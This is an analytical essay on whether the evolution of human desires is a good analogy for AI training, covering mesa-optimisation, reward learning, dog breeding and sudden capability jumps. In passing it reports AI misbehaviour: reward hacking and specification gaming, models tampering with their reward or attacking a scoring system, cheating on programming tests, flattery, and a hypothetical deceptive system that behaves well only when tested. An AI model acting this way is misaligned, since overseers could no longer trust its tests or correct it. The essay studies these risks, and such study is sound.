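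1. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more copies of themselves.
2. It produced people who want food, sex and status, but hardly anyone who wants more copies of their genes.
3. Where those wants evolved, satisfying them usually spread people's genes. In new surroundings it often does not, as when people use contraception.
4. Training also shapes a system by a criterion.
5. So training a system for one end may produce a system that pursues another, and the difference may show only when its surroundings change.

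Training can give a network functions even if it doesn't resemble evolution closely enough for this argument to work. The first three steps describe a single history, and the fourth adds only that training also has a criterion. Most of the dispute is about whether training resembles evolution in the respects that made that history turn out as it did.

### Executing adaptations

The second step relies on the distinction between executing adaptations and maximising fitness. Organisms do what helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than working out what would maximise their fitness now. The distinction comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, took it up in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007).

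Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them got more calories and left more children. A scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people could find, but we still have their tastes. Someone deliberately trying to spread her genes would not eat a cookie unless she was starving. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests that if taste buds maximised fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious.

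Yudkowsky separates the cause of a taste bud from its shape and its consequences. The cause is a long series of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced. The shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want more of what she has just eaten. Today, the consequence may be that she eats too much ice cream and has fewer children. On the selected effects theory, her taste for sugar is not malfunctioning, because ice cream was never part of its Normal conditions.

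The argument from evolution is alarming because people plan, and they pursue their substitutes for fitness with great skill. They invent ice cream, build factories to make it and drive to a shop to buy it. A goose that keeps making the pulling motion after her egg has vanished is also executing an adaptation, but she is not planning anything.

### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms for this idea. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. The person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle was an optimiser, but the cap isn't, because it doesn't search for anything.

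Gradient descent is an optimiser too, since it searches for good weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimiser*, and its criterion the *base objective*. If the network it produces also searches for good plans, the network is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the standard by which it chooses plans is its *mesa-objective*. They summarise the relation between the two objectives, for a network that plans perfectly, as

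θ* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> E[O<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)], where π<sub>θ</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> E[O<sub>mesa</sub>(π | θ)].

Here θ is the weights, π is a way of behaving, and E is an average over situations. Training picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the base objective, while the network picks the behaviour that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective. The first half of the formula does not include the mesa-objective, so training affects that objective only through the behaviour it leads to.

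Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and an agent earns a reward whenever the lamp comes on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can, so they will earn the same reward. Because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, one can tell from the training records that it depends on the lamp. But training scores only what the agents do, so it does not favor either agent. If someone later disconnects the lamp, only the agent that wants to press buttons has a reason to keep pressing.

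*Inner alignment* is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. *Outer alignment* is the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers intend. A reward model that prefers low fares to correct ones is a failure of outer alignment. A failure of inner alignment in this strict sense requires a mesa-optimiser, while goal misgeneralisation does not.

Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as a base optimiser that produced human brains, which are mesa-optimisers. They also explain why brains ended up with objectives of their own. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce her chances of having children twenty years later, whereas disliking pain takes far less computation. They suggest that complex training environments may favour such substitute objectives for the same reason. But they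 offer evolution only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that mesa-optimisers can exist, and they do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it much more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses the example of a squirrel hiding nuts. The squirrel could in principle do this as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it would need to understand winter, eating and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel could understand such things, so selection favoured a compulsion to hide nuts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent similarly reinforces whatever mechanism most easily produces an immediate improvement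 in behaviour. They conclude that a superintelligent system will probably pursue something pointless and alien, and that human extinction would be a side effect. That conclusion is far stronger than step 5, which says only that training *may* produce a system with another end.

### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the argument compares the wrong things. As he explains in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), selection acts on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Selection has little direct influence on what a particular person comes to know or want, because each generation has to learn those things for itself.

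| Level | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations |

Evolution works on the first row and gradient descent on the second, so gradient descent corresponds to what happens in a person's brain during her life.

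Pope explains the taste for ice cream this way. A child eats some, her reward circuits respond, and she becomes more inclined to eat it again. She is a new learner who is rewarded for eating ice cream, rather than one applying an old lesson in new surroundings. Ancestral and modern people are like two training runs on different data, and the results of two such runs usually differ more than one trained system's behavior does when its situation changes. So treating the history of our species as a single training run makes AI systems look less predictable than they are. Pope concludes from the ice cream example that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

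Pope adds that ancestral people had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured reward circuits that made them value it. A language model, by contrast, will presumably have concepts of human values while still in training.

Pope's distinction still holds if one objects that contraception did not require a new generation of learners. A woman who was already an adult when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 could use it to pursue wants she had formed earlier. But her learning had never rewarded her for copies of her genes, so she was not departing from what that learning had favoured.

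Lifetime learning can still produce goals that differ from the criterion that shaped them. If we treat the response of people's reward circuits as the criterion, people come to value other things, such as their friends, and few would swap those friends for a device that stimulated the circuits. This difference is smaller than the one between spreading genes and wanting ice cream, and most people are glad that it exists.

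In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind a development in human history, and that mechanism does not apply to AI, we should not cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases, and that nobody applies it elsewhere. Pope's rule is reasonable when the mechanism is absent, as with the selection of genes that build reward circuits, which has no counterpart in ordinary training. But natural selection and training both score behaviour without scoring the motive behind it, as the lamp example shows, and Pope's distinction between levels does not remove that similarity.

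Hubinger and colleagues had also noticed the difference between levels. They thought that evolution was under pressure to compress the brain's design because a genome specifies a brain only indirectly, and that this pressure favoured a general planner, which is a compact substitute for many separate rules. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it lacks this particular pressure. On their account, training may therefore be less likely than evolution to produce a mesa-optimiser.

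### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner objects to the idea that a system trained by reward will want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He denies that reinforcement learning must, by definition, produce such agents. A reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not have anything to do with reward.

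The claim covers *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network after each action by

change in weights = step size × reward × slope of ln P(action).

Suppose a network has two possible answers and a single weight z, and gives the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). If that probability is 0.4 and the network gives the first answer, the slope of the log probability with respect to z is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a step size of 0.5 and a reward of 1, z rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the probability rises to about 0.47. With a reward of 0, z stays the same. The reward scales the change in z but is not one of the network's inputs, so the network can learn from the reward without representing it.

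Turner's objection only partly undermines the argument from evolution. Someone who reasons from evolution also expects the criterion and the goal to differ, since people don't want fitness. Turner undermines the assumption that a difference is always a failure. A company that rewards its assistant for correct fares wants it to care about fares, and would be alarmed if it cared about reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on the 2025 book, compares faulting people for not maximising their genetic fitness to faulting a language model for not trying to maximise its reward in every possible situation.

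Turner has since written on his website, TurnTrout, that he does not think widespread reward hacking refutes him, because most observed cases are *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a test's expected outputs into a program. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude gradually towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is some evidence for Turner's view, but it concerns only tampering with the reward function. A model might also choose ordinary actions because they earn reward, and Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for this reliably.

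Turner has also changed his mind about his 2022 argument that a network would learn about reward too late to build its goals around it. Pre-trained language models have already been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning starts. If thoughts about reward lead to successful actions, training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner still predicts that standard training will not produce a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself and picks reward over the task in more than 70 per cent of varied tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored do not meet this description, but they suggest that a model can take a strong interest in its score.

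His claim does not extend to systems that predict how much reward each plan will bring and then choose the plan with the highest prediction, because those systems search for high expected reward.

### Breeding dogs

Evolution has no aims and cannot look ahead, whereas developers can inspect a system, test it and train it again. *Selective breeding* therefore compares training to dog breeding. Breeders choose the surroundings in which they judge the animals, just as developers choose the training text and the reward. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

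According to the essay, training has two further advantages over dog breeding. Gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example, while breeders have to wait for useful variants to appear. A language model can also give a reasonably good list of what people want from a companion, a concept no dog is born with. The essay does not claim that this makes a model safe. A model can understand what its developers want without acting on it, and a superintelligent dog might prefer a world of ideal owners to one of actual people.

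*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that people who train AI systems are more like natural selection than like engineers, because they do not know what structures produce the behaviour they reward. This is true, but it does not mean they cannot get the behaviour they want, since dog breeders produced friendly dogs without knowing anything about genes.

Deception is a more serious problem. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimiser that understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such a system would pass its tests because it knew it was being tested. Retraining might teach it to hide its aims better, and inspection is not yet reliable enough to depend on, as the work on Claude's circuits showed. This problem did not arise in domestication, because a wolf could not pretend to be tame for the sake of its descendants. The ability to retrain is an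 advantage over evolution, but a smaller one when the system knows about the retraining.

### Counting the cases

Human evolution is a single case, and people disagree about how it turned out. *Evolution Solved Alignment* counts gene copies and concludes that human intelligence was an enormous success for evolution. It argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of an earlier one. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* likewise finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection". One reply is that a large population shows what people's wants led to in the past, and that birth rates have since fallen in many rich countries. Both sides have their facts right, but they disagree because one judges the results so far while the other judges what people aim at.

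*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never a fixed target. The traits that selection favours change with the surroundings, whereas developers can hold a training criterion constant. If this is right, the comparison suggests that AI systems should be *more* likely than people to do what selection favoured in them. But a constant criterion does not help when the training examples never distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes, as the agents that ran past the coin showed.

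A defender of the argument can say that human evolution deserves extra weight because it was the only process before AI to produce a general intelligence. Simplicia, a character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, answers that we constantly train deep learning systems for very specific tasks and get what we trained for. Both have a point. The deep learning successes are numerous but mostly involve narrow systems, and evolution, the one general case, is a different kind of optimiser.

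Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* offers more cases, describing many systems in which a slow outer process constrains a faster inner one that may be misguided. A firm's managers can plan badly for years, but bankruptcy eventually stops them. Such cases suggest that the inner process often departs from what the outer one selects for, and that the outer process can limit the damage as long as it keeps operating and the inner process can't escape it.

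### Three uses of the comparison

People use human evolution to show that goals can diverge from the criterion, to estimate how often they will, and to predict which goals will appear. These claims need very different amounts of support.

One clear case is enough to show that selection can produce capable planners who do not aim at what it favoured, and human evolution provides one. A network trained on CoinRun had already shown a similar divergence, so the human case is no longer needed to prove that training can cause one. But the human case also shows that understanding the selection criterion need not lead a planner to aim at it. Biologists know exactly what genetic fitness is, and they don't want it any more than other people do. Pope's point about concepts limits this lesson, because people learned about fitness only after their reward circuits had evolved, whereas a language model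 may understand its developers' aims before they start to reward it.

The comparison fails as an estimate of how often optimising processes produce systems with divergent goals. Suppose we know nothing about this rate, p, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After one case of divergence, the probability density for p is 2p. The average estimate is then 2/3, but there is a 90 per cent chance that p lies between about 0.22 and 0.97. If we add dogs as a second case and count them as not diverging, the average falls to 1/2. Even these vague estimates hold only if AI training belongs in the same class as evolution and breeding, and if we picked our cases at random. But people cite human evolution because it diverged. The conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book requires a high value of p, so it has to rest on other arguments. Lawfare's review counts the difficulty of alignment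 among the questions the book does not settle.

The comparison with evolution is weakest at predicting particular goals. Dan Hendrycks has argued, according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. Animals have such drives because animals without them left fewer offspring. Heylighen describes evolved preferences as stand-ins for natural selection, like the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The stand-ins a system acquires depend on what eliminated its predecessors. Companies copy models that customers will pay for, and a model that resisted being switched off would probably sell badly. This selection pressure could change if models spread by copying themselves. A system might still seek resources because they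 help with its task, but we can predict that from the task without appealing to evolution.

A rough rule about where to look does carry over. Evolution produced substitutes for fitness that were easy to build and usually went together with it, so developers should look for features that are easy to learn and usually go together with a high score. The rule would have led them to test for flattery, which *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares to the squirrel's compulsion. But flattery is poor evidence that you don't get what you train for. The same page notes that training often reinforced it, and if reviewers preferred flattering answers, their companies got what they trained for. In that case the fault was in the criterion, and evolution can't have that fault because nobody intended natural selection to favour anything.

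Other evidence from current models has no close biological precedent. After Anthropic's model learned to cheat on programming tests, how far it misbehaved in other ways depended on whether its instructions had allowed the cheating. *Selective breeding* remarks of findings like this that people don't usually change character so much because of a few recent rewards. The experiment supports the general warning that training can produce more than developers rewarded, but studying squirrels or dogs would not have led anyone to try changing the instructions.

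### Testing a biological comparison

Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about AI from biology can test the comparison in three steps:

1. Name the mechanism that the two cases share, in words that are literally true of both.
2. List the differences.
3. Say which difference would reverse the conclusion, and how one could find out whether it holds.

Pope illustrates the need for the first step with an imaginary carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers also have to worry about fires, but they can learn nothing about them from this company. Saying that evolution and training both optimise something does not identify a shared mechanism any more than saying that two companies both make cars.

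Pope's main target is the *sharp left turn*, the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, while the methods that kept them safe stop working. By his rough count, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. If human culture saves even one part in 10,000, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human capabilities jumped because culture began to preserve what brains were already learning very quickly. AI developers already keep a network's weights, and a well-known method with an inner and an outer learning process used only 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner one as on the outer one. Pope accepts that AI systems might cause a rapid advance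 by speeding up AI research, but he points out that the mechanism would be different.

| Comparison | Shared mechanism | Important differences | What would reverse the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People evolved to want sugar, so an AI system may pursue a substitute for the intended end | Both processes score behaviour, not motives | Training sets weights directly, and developers can add examples | Training examples that separate the intended end from every substitute the system could learn |
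| Human abilities grew suddenly, so those of AI systems will too | A fast learner starts to keep results that it used to lose | Developers already keep the weights, and the gap between inner and outer learning is much smaller | No such store of lost learning in AI; the conclusion would regain support if agents that learned for months in use began to pass on what they had previously lost |
| Breeding made dogs friendly, so training can make AI systems friendly | People choose which behaviour to favour | An AI system may understand the test and behave well because of it | Worse behaviour when the system has reason to think that nobody is testing it |

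The condition in the entry for sugar is hard to meet because nobody can list every substitute in advance. Developers can still test the substitutes they think of. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels helped, but someone first had to think of moving it.
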